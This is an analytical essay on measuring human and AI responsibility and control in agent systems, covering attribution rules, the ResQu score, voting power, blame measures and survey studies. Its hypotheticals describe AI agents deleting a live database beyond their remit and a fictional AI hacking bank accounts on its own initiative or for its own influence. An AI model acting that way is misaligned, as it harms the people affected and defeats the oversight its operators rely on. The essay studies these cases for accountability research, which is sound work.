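An experiment with a language model shows how such a calculation can assign no share of an effect to an instructor. The model acted as a planner, telling two software actors which objects to collect and where to deliver them. When the researchers forced one actor to disobey and pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the planner told it to deliver the object to the green location. The Shapley calculation attributed the entire effect that passed through the agents to the actor and none to the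 planner because, as Triantafyllou and colleagues explain, the planner could not affect the environment directly.

The zero results from the fixed-default rule. To test the planner alone, the calculation changes its instructions but has the actors do what they originally did. To test the actor alone, it has the actor do what it would have done after receiving the new instruction. The new instruction therefore never makes a difference by itself. The zero applies only to the planner's response to the disobedience. Measuring the effect of the planner's original instruction would start by changing that instruction.

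The treatment of supervisors is more troubling. Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the estimated chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. The more the simulated clinician trusted the AI, the less of the effect was attributed to the clinician, and a clinician who never overrode the AI was attributed none. They consider this intuitive, since a clinician who trusts the AI heavily rarely acts. But a supervisor who approves everything unread would also be attributed none of the effect for how the case unfolded afterwards. The calculation uses what the supervisor would have done, which may be very different from what the supervisor had a duty to do.

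The division between agents and environment also depends on which effect is measured first. Suppose one configuration file both opens live access and tells the agent to delete the database, and neither would have happened without the file. The data would have survived if access alone had been closed, or if the agent alone had not tried to delete it, so the two effects measured separately add up to 200 per cent of the loss. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid double counting by measuring the effect through the agents first and assigning the remainder to the environment. In this example, that assigns 100 per cent to the agent's route and nothing to the open access. Measuring the access first would reverse those shares and still account for the whole loss.

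### An agent that chooses its own means

So far the operator's instruction has specified the harmful act. Now suppose the operator only asks the agent to free up disk space, and the agent decides to delete the live database. Let *m* be the chance that the agent would delete the database when given that goal.

Under the fixed-default rule, the agent still gets the whole loss. Under the normal-response rule, if the operator goes first, the request raises the expected harm from 0 to *m*, and the agent's actual choice raises it from *m* to 1. If the agent goes first, it gets the whole loss. Averaging the two orders gives the operator *m*/2 and the agent 1 − *m*/2. Under the new-contribution rule, the operator always goes first, so the operator gets *m* and the agent gets 1 − *m*. This calculation applies Janzing and colleagues' idea to the expected harm on one occasion instead of to uncertainty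 over many occasions.

| Chance that the request leads the agent to delete the data | Agent's share, fixed default | Agent's share, normal response | Agent's share, new contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the agent simply obeys) | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 100% | 99.5% | 99% |

The rules give completely different results for an agent that simply obeys, but nearly the same results for one that did something very unlikely. A reviewer who can show that the agent's choice was improbable therefore doesn't need to decide which rule is right.

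However, the reviewer does need an estimate of *m*, which would usually mean rerunning the agent many times with the same request and settings. The estimate depends on how the reviewer describes the act. The agent may have a 1 per cent chance of deleting this database but a 20 per cent chance of deleting something it should have kept. The narrower description increases the agent's share, so an operator would prefer it.

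### When upstream design counts as control

An agent's willingness to delete a database without asking also results from how a developer trained it. Let *D* = 1 if the training left the agent willing to carry out an instruction to delete the database, so that *A* = min(*D*, *I*). If the operator again gives an explicit instruction, the rules divide the loss as follows.

| Rule | Developer | Operator | Agent |
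|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility (not a share) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed default | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Normal response | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| New contribution | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Under the normal-response rule, adding the developer raises the agent's share from 1/2 to 2/3. Setting the agent's action is enough to produce the loss, while the developer and the operator can produce it only together. The new-contribution rule instead assigns the whole loss to the developer and the operator, because the training and the instruction together determined what the agent would do.

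Training is a but-for cause of almost everything an agent does, including its useful work. If but-for causation were enough for control, the developer would control almost every act of every copy. A stricter test is how much the design determined the particular act, compared with another design the developer could have chosen.

Suppose the agent deletes a live database in 3 per cent of clean-up tasks, but would have done so in only 1 per cent if the developer had trained it differently. To say whether the training caused a particular deletion, we need to know whether the differently trained agent would also have deleted the database on that task. Triantafyllou and colleagues handle this kind of problem by assuming "noise monotonicity", which here means that we can rank tasks by luck and that the ranking is the same under either training. The 1 per cent of tasks that would end in deletion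 under the alternative training are then all among the 3 per cent that do so under the actual training, so two out of three deletions would not have happened under the alternative. Without that assumption, the proportion could be anywhere from two-thirds to all of them.

The design was therefore probably a cause of this deletion, but it did not fully determine it, since the agent completed 97 per cent of such tasks without deleting anything it shouldn't have. It seems too strong to say that the developer controlled this one act. If the developer had built the agent to wipe any database it was working on at the end of a task, the design would have determined the deletion almost completely, much as an explicit instruction would.

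A developer can still have considerable control over how often such deletions happen. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin measure something like this for a whole policy, such as letting an AI decide cases when it is confident. They define its blameworthiness, compared with an alternative policy, as

max(0, chance of error under the policy − chance of error under the alternative).

For the two ways of training, the formula gives 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. The score is then discounted if the policy makes decisions cheaper. The discount may help someone decide whether a policy was reasonable, but it would not belong in a measure of causal contribution, because cutting costs does not prevent any of the extra errors.

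### How people rate an AI in a chain

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people judge such chains. In five online studies, British and American participants read a fictional report about an AI that had hacked hundreds of bank accounts. They rated how much each party caused the losses, how much it was to blame, how well it could foresee them, and how likely the losses would have been without its contribution. Each rating had its own scale from 0 to 100, so the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

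In Study 1, a user asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided on its own to hack accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80 and the user 42. When they explained their answers, 26 per cent mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20 per cent mentioned autonomy and 18 per cent said a party had broken a norm.

Study 2 varied how much the AI decided. In one version, the user told it to get money by infiltrating the bank's accounts. In another, he set only the goal, as before. In the third, he only told the AI about his political ambitions, and it decided to gather money for its own influence. In Study 3, the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking.

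| Version | Causal rating: human | Causal rating: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human sets the goal, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI sets the goal, human chooses to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

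When the instruction specified the hack, participants rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, whichever of them had given the instruction. When it specified only a harmless goal, they gave the higher rating to whoever chose to hack. But they rated the AI lower than a human in the same position, at 80 versus 93 for choosing to hack and 27 versus 51 for setting only the goal.

The but-for test does not explain the gap between 82 and 62, because participants thought the losses about equally unlikely without the human's order and without the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI that follows orders as having little autonomy and so trace the cause back to the person who directed it. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, in which one human gave an order to another and participants generally saw the one who carried it out as the cause.

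Participants may have been responding to the report's labels as well as to who chose the means. The report calls Brown "a malicious user" when he orders the hack, but only "a user" when he sets the goal. It calls the AI "rogue" when the AI orders the hack, but not when the AI sets only the goal.

In Study 4, Carro and Lagnado added the developer.

| Version | Human | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
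| Human orders the hack; the developer knew of the risk and released the AI anyway | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| AI chooses to hack; the developer had not tested it sufficiently | 38 | 73 | 82 |

In these causal ratings, participants rated the developer at least as highly as the AI when the AI chose the hack, although the 9-point difference was not quite statistically significant. They also blamed the developer more than the AI, by 82 to 68. Carro and Lagnado take such results as evidence against a "responsibility gap", in which those who deploy very autonomous systems escape responsibility. However, the developer behaved badly in both versions. The study can't show how people would rate a careful developer whose design still made the hack possible, so we can't tell from it whether they regard design itself as control.

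Study 5 described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. The split made little difference when the human had ordered the hack. When the AI chose to hack, the language model was rated 69, the tool 78 and the human 25. The human's rating in Study 2 was 51. Listing the AI's components separately lowered the human's rating, much as it lowered the human parties' Shapley shares in the three-party example. Carro and Lagnado report that the AI's rating fell from 80 to 69, but 69 is the rating for the language model alone, and the average for the two components is 73.5.

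The fall from 51 to 25 probably overstates the effect of splitting the AI, because it compares different groups of people who read slightly different reports. In Study 2, Brown explained that he wanted money for a political campaign. Studies 1, 4 and 5 left that out, and participants in Study 1 rated him 42. Measured from 42, the split lowered his rating by 17 points rather than 26, and the developer's effect on the human's rating shrinks from Carro and Lagnado's 13 points to 4.

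There are other reasons for caution. Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159 people for Study 2, but the three groups they analysed total 162. For the role swap, some averages in their text differ from those in their tables; the figures above come from the tables. All five studies use the same fictional bank robbery, and they measure what people say about it, not what jurors or regulators would decide in a real case.

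The ratings are not shares, so we can compare only their order with the rules for dividing a chain. When the human orders the hack, the fixed-default rule ranks the AI above the human, while the normal-response rule and the degree of responsibility rank them equally. Only the new-contribution rule ranks the human first, as participants did, but it assigns no share to an obedient AI, which participants rated 62. When the AI chooses the hack, all three rules for dividing the loss rank the AI first, provided that hacking a bank was an unlikely response to the request.

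The role swap is harder to explain. If only a party's place in the chain matters, a human who obeys an AI should be rated below the AI, but participants rated the obedient human at 84 and the AI at 56. The new-contribution rule can explain this if participants assumed that a person told by a chatbot to rob a bank would usually refuse, while an AI given the same order would usually comply. The order would then have done much less to determine the human's conduct than the AI's. Carro and Lagnado give a similar explanation in terms of autonomy, but they did not ask participants how likely each party was to obey.

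The same rule predicts that the human's rating will fall when he stops setting even the goal, because his words then determine less of what the AI does. The rating fell only from 51 to 48, which was not statistically significant. The rules also fail to match the ratings when the developer had skipped the testing. Participants then gave high ratings to both the developer and the AI, whereas the rules assign the AI either most of the loss or, when the training and the request determined its choice, none of it.

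## Measuring the human share of control over many decisions

The measures so far start from a single harmful outcome, so they can mislead about how much a supervisor controls an agent in general. Suppose an agent must ask permission before each change to a database. Over a year it asks 1,000 times, the supervisor approves every request within seconds, and ten of the changes destroy data. Refusing any one of those ten would have prevented that loss, so the supervisor has a degree of responsibility of 1 for each. Yet if the company had removed the approval step, the agent would have made the same 1,000 changes.

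Standing control is the extent to which a party's conduct determines what a system does over many decisions. This supervisor could have stopped every loss but had no standing control, at least given how they used their power. The difference matters most before anything has gone wrong, when a company or regulator is deciding whether an approval step is worth having.

### The uncertainty that the AI leaves open

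In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a measure of the human share of control over many decisions. They reject the counting measure for this purpose because it scores one known set of actions, while a designer needs an average over future events.

Their model treats the human and the automation as two sources of information about the world. The world is in one of several states (for example, the database is live or a test copy). Each party observes some signs of the state, estimates how likely each state is and selects an action. The system's design determines how the two selections combine into the action that takes place, *Z*. Anyone using the model has to supply probabilities for how often each state occurs, how well each party recognises it, and how the human responds to the automation's advice.

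The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If a decision has possible results with probabilities *p*, its entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

A decision that goes each way half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. One that goes the same way nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and one that never varies has none. The human's score is

*H*(*Z* given *Y*) / *H*(*Z*),

where *Y* stands for everything the automation observed, inferred and selected. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the final action once we know all of that, and the denominator is the total uncertainty about the final action. A score of 0 means that the automation's variables completely determine the action. A score of 1 means that they reveal nothing about it.

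Suppose an agent recommends deleting half of the files it examines and keeping the rest. The supervisor makes the final decision, usually following the recommendation but sometimes overriding it at random.

| Share of recommendations overridden | Supervisor's score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% (a coin flip) | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

The last row is correct, though it may be surprising. A supervisor who always does the opposite of what the agent recommends is perfectly predictable from the recommendation, so no uncertainty remains about the supervisor's decision.

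### A weapon system with a human in the loop

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that detects objects, classifies each one as a target or not, and involves a human operator before it fires. The design would have complied with the American and British policies of the time. The operator and the automation observe different properties of each object, such as its optical and electromagnetic signatures. The operator and the automation each have a sensitivity, which is the number of standard deviations between the average readings for targets and non-targets. The operator knows how good the automation is, combines both sources of evidence rationally and makes the final decision.

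When one object in five is a target and the operator and the designers agree on how bad each kind of mistake is, the operator's score depends mainly on the ratio of the two sensitivities.

| Automation's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Operator's score |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
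| More than triple | Close to 0 |

These scores are low because a rational operator relies on the better evidence, even with the authority to overrule the automation every time. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile" as a way to keep meaningful human control. They also find that the score is the same whether the weapon waits for permission to fire or fires unless the operator aborts. That result depends on leaving time out of the model. If the operator is slow, distracted or asleep, only the weapon that doesn't need permission will fire.

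The operator's score rises when the automation is designed around different costs of mistakes from the operator's. When the automation is three times as sensitive as the operator, the score is normally below 10 per cent. It rises to 40–50 per cent if their thresholds for firing differ by more than a factor of ten, because the operator then has good reason to discount the advice. A buyer could therefore raise the human score by choosing a system built to somebody else's priorities, but this does not seem to improve control.

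### Noise, agreement and stakes

A supervisor who rolls a ten-sided die to decide when to override the agent scores 0.47. A reviewer who inspects every file herself and never looks at the agent's recommendation can score lower, even though switching off the agent would change none of her decisions. If she and the agent are each right 95 per cent of the time, independently of each other, they agree on about 90 per cent of the files and she scores 0.45. Her score falls to 0.14 if both are right 99 per cent of the time, and to 0 if both are always right.

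The formula produces this result because it measures association. The ordinary records of the independent reviewer and a rubber stamp might look alike, although an investigator could easily tell them apart by giving both some false recommendations. Douer and Meyer describe the score as the human's *unique* contribution. For some purposes that is what a company needs to know, since a reviewer who nearly always agrees with an agent the company already has will change very little. As a measure of control, though, the score attributes everything the reviewer and the AI have in common to the AI.

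Swapping the agent and the supervisor in the formula shows this. Once we know which action the supervisor selected, no uncertainty remains about the final action, so the agent's score is 0. With a supervisor who approves everything, both parties score 0. Averaging over both orders in which the parties can be considered, as the Shapley value does, would give each 1/2.

The way a log records decisions also affects the score. In the opening example, the agent only asked to go ahead. If the log contains only each request and the supervisor's answer, the agent's entries never vary, so all the uncertainty comes from the supervisor. A supervisor who refused one request in 1,000 would then score 1, whether they chose which one to refuse by careful judgment or at random. A supervisor who never refused would have no score, because the formula would divide zero by zero. The formula gives the expected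 score of 0 only if the log records what the agent asked to do and the final action is what happened to the database.

Entropy also doesn't measure what is at stake in each decision. When recommendations are evenly split, a supervisor who overrides one in 1,000 scores about 0.01, even if every override prevents a disaster.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) suggests judging human oversight instead by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Suppose one supervisor refuses a random tenth of the 1,000 requests, and another refuses eight of the ten harmful ones and nothing else. On average, the first prevents one loss and blocks 99 harmless changes, while the second prevents eight losses. This standard clearly distinguishes skilled refusals from random ones. But it measures the quality of oversight rather than the amount of control, since a malicious supervisor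 who let through only the harmful requests would have a great deal of control and score very badly.

Neither standard captures control that somebody exercises in advance. If the operator instructs the agent never to touch live databases and the agent always complies, the instruction is part of the automation in the ResQu formula, so the operator's influence on those decisions counts as the agent's. Gaube and colleagues allow for this kind of influence by distinguishing real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs and redesign or retrain the system.

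### What the model assumes

The ResQu formula requires a stationary system, whose probabilities stay the same over time. The system must also be ergodic, so that those probabilities can be estimated from a long enough record of its behaviour. Supervisors learn and get tired, and developers replace one version of a model with another, so a score based on last year's log may not be accurate for this year's agent. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score at intervals to see whether it stabilizes, and varying the inputs to see how much it changes. They add that exact values are often unnecessary, since a rough ratio of the two parties' abilities can narrow the score to a limited range.

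The weapon analysis requires assumptions that the general formula does not: a rational operator, full knowledge of the automation's accuracy, and independent observations. Douer and Meyer call this a best case. Assuming rationality also answers part of the objection about noise, because a rational operator would never override the automation at random.

Supervisors of software agents have a harder time getting independent observations, because they often see only the agent's own summary of the action it proposes. A supervisor in that position has no evidence beyond the agent's, so if they are rational and share the agent's priorities, they would follow its recommendation and score 0.

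### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

People are not always rational, so Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on students at Tel Aviv University. The task imitated quality control in a factory. Participants saw rectangles of varying height and classified each as an intact or defective item. Defective items tended to be taller. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the item. Participants gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

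In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 60 participants to an easy or a hard version of the task, which differed in how much the heights overlapped. Each participant did 100 trials with each of two systems, one right 69 per cent of the time and the other 87 per cent. The first 50 trials with each system were for practice. The researchers compared three quantities. Theoretical responsibility was the score an ideally rational person would get in the same position. Measured responsibility came from applying the same formula to what participants actually did. Felt responsibility came from a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 7.

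| Participant | System | Theoretical | Measured | Felt (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were fairly close except when less accurate participants used the accurate system. These participants should have followed it almost all the time, but their measured responsibility was nearly four times the ideal. Douer and Meyer attribute this to participants overestimating their own ability. They also did worse than the system would have done alone, so they would have been better off ignoring the rectangles and following the light. Here a higher human score meant worse decisions, which is a milder and more realistic version of the objection about noise.

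The second experiment tested the prediction about conflicting priorities. In it, 30 less accurate participants worked with two systems of equally high sensitivity. One used the threshold that suited the participants' payoffs. The other was set to catch so many defects that it also flagged 65 per cent of the intact items. Theoretical responsibility was 12 per cent with the first system and 73 per cent with the second, while measured responsibility was 43 and 85 per cent. As the model predicts, participants relied less on the system with the unsuitable threshold, but they again relied too little on the suitable one.

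Across the six conditions, theoretical and measured responsibility had a correlation of 0.98, so the model ranks the conditions well even though its predicted values are not all accurate. The predictions ranged from 12 to 87 per cent, while the measurements ranged only from 43 to 85 per cent.

Felt responsibility also correlated closely with measured responsibility (0.94), but a further analysis suggested that participants based their answers more on how good the system seemed than on how much they had contributed. The ratings also may not capture felt responsibility, because none of the three items behind them mentioned responsibility. The items asked whether participants had used the system's indications, relied on them more than on their own ability, and could have done as well without them. Another item asked whether a human aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification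 process". Less accurate participants rating the accurate system averaged 4.3 on that item and 2.5 on the other three. Douer and Meyer rescaled the two sets of answers before comparing them and found the same pattern in both. Still, the raw averages are consistent with people regarding someone as responsible for a process to which that person adds little.

### Scoring a single past decision

In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading, and its chief executive resigned after an inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its risk systems. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether people should always have to resign in such cases, given how many false alarms these systems produce. They propose three measures of human responsibility for past events.

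The first applies the original formula to a record of repeated use. It gives an average, so it cannot score a single event, where each variable has only one value.

The second measures how much of the information behind one decision came from the human. It compares three estimates of the probabilities: one based on the system's output alone, one based on the human's own observations alone, and one that combines both correctly. If *D*(system) is the distance from the combined estimate to the system's and *D*(human) is its distance to the human's, the human share is

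*D*(system) / (*D*(system) + *D*(human)).

The human share is higher when the combined estimate is closer to the human's own. The Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard way to compare two probability distributions, measures how close they are.

The third measure is how reasonable the chosen action was. It is *e* raised to the expected value of the chosen action, divided by *e* raised to the expected value of the best available action. The best action scores 1, and worse ones score less.

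Douer and Meyer work through a case in which a system raises an alarm and the human dismisses it. The alarm alone implies a 72 per cent chance of a real problem, the human's own observation alone implies 1 per cent, and together they imply 8 per cent. The system is generally more accurate than the human, but this observation was so clear that the human share of the information is 79 per cent. Dismissing the alarm had an expected value of 7.6 and accepting it −8.4, so dismissing it was fully reasonable, even though the problem turned out to be real and the human had supplied most of the information that led to the bad outcome.

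The second measure is fairer than the original formula to a human who independently agrees with the AI, because it gives the human a share of one half when both reach the same estimate. But it assumes that the human combined the evidence correctly. If the same person had ignored their own observation and accepted the alarm, their share would still have been 79 per cent, and only the third measure would have fallen. In the database example, a supervisor who saw only the agent's description of its request would get a share of 0, whatever they then decided.

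The third measure depends on the units of the payoffs. In the example, accepting the alarm is 16 points worse than dismissing it, so its score is practically 0. Dividing all the payoffs by 10 raises the score to 0.20, and dividing them by 100 raises it to 0.85, even though the decision is the same. Douer and Meyer note that the scores are nearly always close to 0 or 1, but that is partly because of the numbers they chose. A court or a company could use the measure to identify the best action but should not give much weight to the values below 1.

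### Voting power

Political scientists have a much older way to measure control before the event. In 1946 Lionel Penrose proposed measuring a voter's power as the chance of being decisive if everyone else votes yes or no at random, with equal probability. John Banzhaf independently arrived at the same idea, now known as the Banzhaf index, in 1965. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik applied the Shapley value to voting in 1954.

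On the weighted panel, the two-vote classifier is decisive in three of the four ways the humans can vote, which gives it a power of 3/4. Each human has a power of 1/4. These numbers come from the panel's rules, so they stay the same whatever the panel decides.

An approval step is a vote that passes only if both the agent and the supervisor say yes. Each is decisive when the other says yes, which happens in half of the possible combinations of votes, so each has a power of 1/2. James Coleman's 1971 indices separate two kinds of power that this figure combines. The power to prevent is the proportion of successful combinations that a voter could have defeated, and the power to initiate is the proportion of failed combinations that the voter could have made succeed. The supervisor's power to prevent is 1, because the action can't go ahead without the supervisor's yes. The supervisor's power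 to initiate is 1/3, because the agent says no in two of the three failed combinations.

The indices have the opposite limitation to the ResQu score, because they measure formal authority and not how it is used. A supervisor who reads every request and one who approves them all unread have the same voting power, because they have the same veto. The weapon operator, whose decision is always final, has a power of 1 and the automation has a power of 0, even when the operator's ResQu score is below 20 per cent.

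| | Voting power | ResQu score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor with a veto who approves everything | 1/2 | 0 |
| Weapon operator with much less accurate automation | 1 | Close to 1 |
| Weapon operator with much more accurate automation | 1 | Close to 0 |

Critics object that real voters do not toss coins. Someone could replace the coin tosses with the frequencies in an agent's log, but the result would describe how the parties usually behave rather than what the rules allow. Both are worth knowing. Low voting power means the company has to change the supervisor's authority. High voting power with a low ResQu score suggests that the supervisor lacks the information, time, skill or willingness to refuse, or that the agent is usually right.

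Brian Barry drew a related distinction in 1980 between power and luck. A voter who always agrees with the majority gets the desired result every time without ever being decisive. Similarly, the reviewer who inspects every file herself and agrees with the agent gets the result she wants but has a low ResQu score.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the system or the company behind it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which credits the idea to a 2019 paper by Elish, gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a harmful combination of drugs. The blame falls on the nurse whose job has become checking the chatbot's advice.

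Douer and Meyer present their model partly as a way to expose such cases, in which a person has a duty to supervise and full authority to intervene but has almost no effect on what the system does. A score of 0 does not show whether the supervisor is at fault. The supervisor who approved 1,000 requests unread scores 0, and so would one who studied each request but had no way to tell a live database from a test copy. Comparing measured with theoretical responsibility helps to distinguish the two. If an ideal supervisor with the same information and time would also have scored close to 0, the design left almost no room for control. If the ideal score was 60 per cent, the supervisor neglected an opportunity to influence the outcome.

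That comparison would have to allow for how much attention people can sustain. The best-known example is the 2018 Uber crash, after which the safety driver pleaded guilty. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, notes that the driver was streaming a television programme, and treats this as a case of vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to notice problems while they passively monitor a system. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and in Htin's view the driver became a "liability sponge" for the design's failures. Watching television was still a choice, and an attentive driver might have braked, though the driver's defenders can say that few people could maintain the attention the job required.

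The students in Douer and Meyer's experiments trusted the better system too little. They worked in short sessions, judged every item, and received feedback after each answer. A supervisor who clicks through approvals for a year does a very different job, so the experiments are weak evidence that such a supervisor would not rely on the system too much.

Htin worries that laws requiring human oversight will create more liability sponges. If a hospital buys an AI because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, its doctors cannot verify the AI's findings, and a regulator that requires them to do so is in effect requiring a breach of duty. Htin would instead hold the organisation deploying the AI liable in negligence if it puts a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities. Htin would also presume the developer negligent when an unexplained harm occurs, unless the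 developer can show that it followed a recognised standard.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, offers overseers some protection. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), it requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. This requirement is closer to voting power than to the ResQu score because it concerns what overseers could do, but it also covers what they can understand, which a formal veto does not. Gaube and colleagues likewise hold that to intervene, a person needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the causal influence to act on it. A supervisor who never overrides an excellent system could meet both conditions and still have a ResQu score of 0.

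Proving that an overseer has this ability may be difficult. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027 only contracts, if anything, will settle whether a human fallback is real. An operator with more bargaining power than its supervisors, or a developer with more than its customers, could use those contracts to shift liability onto them. Regulators need not accept the result. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a February 2026 warning from the Dutch data protection authority that organisations deploying highly autonomous agents remain fully accountable for the data protection and security risks.

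## Adding what each party knew and should have known

A party's degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what anyone knew. In the three-party example, the operator scores 1 for leaving live access open, whether someone had warned them about the agent or they had good reason to think it was harmless. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a second score, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a party could expect to have, given its beliefs before it acted.

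To calculate it, we list the situations the party considered possible. Each one combines some facts (is this database live?) with a causal model (what will the agent do if it has access?), because people can be unsure about either. We then work out the party's degree of responsibility in each situation, multiply it by the probability the party gave to that situation, and add up the results:

degree of blame = Σ (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in it).

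Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen. One rifle holds a live bullet and the others hold blanks, but no marksman knows who has the bullet. They all shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. Each thought he had a one in ten chance of having the bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The same degrees would apply to ten engineers who each wipe a different one of ten databases, knowing that one is live but not which.

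A marksman who was wrongly certain that he had a blank has a responsibility of 1 and a blame of 0. The degrees of blame need not add up to 1 either. If each of the ten had thought he had an even chance of holding the bullet, their blame would total 5.

Backup causes complicate the calculation. Suppose an engineer sends a delete command without checking what else is running, and considers these four situations equally likely.

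| Situation | Her degree of responsibility |
|---|---|
| The data are already gone | 0 |
| Another command lands at the same instant | 1/2 |
| Another command lands a minute later | 1 |
| There is no other command | 1 |

Her degree of blame is the average, 5/8. Chockler and Halpern get the same figure for Suzy, who is unsure when Billy will throw his rock. The value in the third row and her degree of blame both fall to 1/2 under the versions of the measure that give only 1/2 to a command that lands first.

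### How much an action raised the risk

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, leave out the degree of responsibility and compare probabilities directly. If a party did *a* and could have done *b* instead, the blameworthiness of *a* relative to *b* is

max(0, chance of harm with *a* − chance of harm with *b*) × (*N* − extra cost of *b*)/*N*.

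The extra cost is 0 if *b* would have cost less, and *N* is a number larger than any of the costs. The party's score is the highest result for any alternative. The second factor is the discount for cost that Friedenberg and Halpern later applied to groups. It reflects the fact that people do not usually blame Bob for failing to save Tom if Bob could have saved him only by giving up his own life.

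Suppose the operator thought that open access carried a 1 per cent risk of losing the data and that closing it would remove the risk. If closing it would have cost nothing, the operator's blameworthiness is 0.01. If closing it would have cost $5,000 in delays, blameworthiness falls to 0.005 when *N* is $10,000 and to 0.0095 when *N* is $100,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the size of this discount is somewhat subjective.

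| Risk the operator believed open access carried | Score if closing access was free | Score if closing it cost half of *N* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.50 |

In every row, the operator does the same thing and the data disappear, but the operator who never considered the risk gets the lowest score.

The score also depends on how the reviewer describes the outcome. If the operator left access open for 100 separate tasks, each with an independent 1 per cent risk of data loss, the chance of losing data at least once was 63 per cent. The operator scores 0.01 if the outcome is described as this particular loss, but 0.63 if it is described as at least one loss across the 100 tasks.

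In the three-party example, the degree of blame is also 0.01, because the operator expected to be responsible only in the 1 per cent of cases that ended in a loss. Degree of blame and blameworthiness differ when something else would have caused the same harm. Suppose the operator is certain that the old clean-up script will wipe the database tonight, and tells an agent to wipe it at the same moment. The operator's degree of blame is 1/2, but their blameworthiness is 0, because they thought the data would disappear anyway. The fishermen who each expected the others to overfish had blameworthiness close to zero for the same reason.

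Blameworthiness does not depend on whether the harm happened, so two operators who took the same risk get the same score even if only one of them was lucky. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore treat blameworthiness as one part of moral responsibility, along with actual causation and intention. Roughly, a party intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action been unable to affect that outcome. An operator who left access open to save time would have done so even if this could not have led to data loss, so they did not intend the loss.

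### The beliefs a party should have held

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that we clearly don't want to use the estimate of a driver who has had several beers and sincerely believes he is unlikely to hit anyone. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading its warnings, they would use the probabilities the doctor would have had after reading them. Likewise, if the developer's documentation put the risk of open access at 20 per cent and the operator never read it, the operator's score rises from 0.01 to 0.20.

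The law has used both standards. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts models of liability that require actual knowledge of the facts with models based on negligence, which require a party to understand and avoid reasonably foreseeable consequences. An operator who knew nothing of the risk could be liable under the second kind of model but not the first. Chockler and Halpern, citing Hart and Honoré, add that some legal theories use the party's beliefs after the event. By then the operator knows that the agent overstepped and that nobody stopped it, so the operator's degree of blame equals its degree of responsibility, which is 1.

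The formulas do not determine what a party should have believed. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the reviewer can use whatever probabilities they consider appropriate, and Chockler and Halpern leave lawyers to persuade a court of what the party should have believed. For a doctor, lawyers can appeal to an established medical literature. The nearest equivalents for an operator are the developer's documentation and reports of incidents with similar agents. If courts relied on the documentation, developers would have a reason to warn about every conceivable failure, since each warning would raise the operator's score. A developer that had not tested its agent could also plead ignorance, unless the standard covered what it should have tested.

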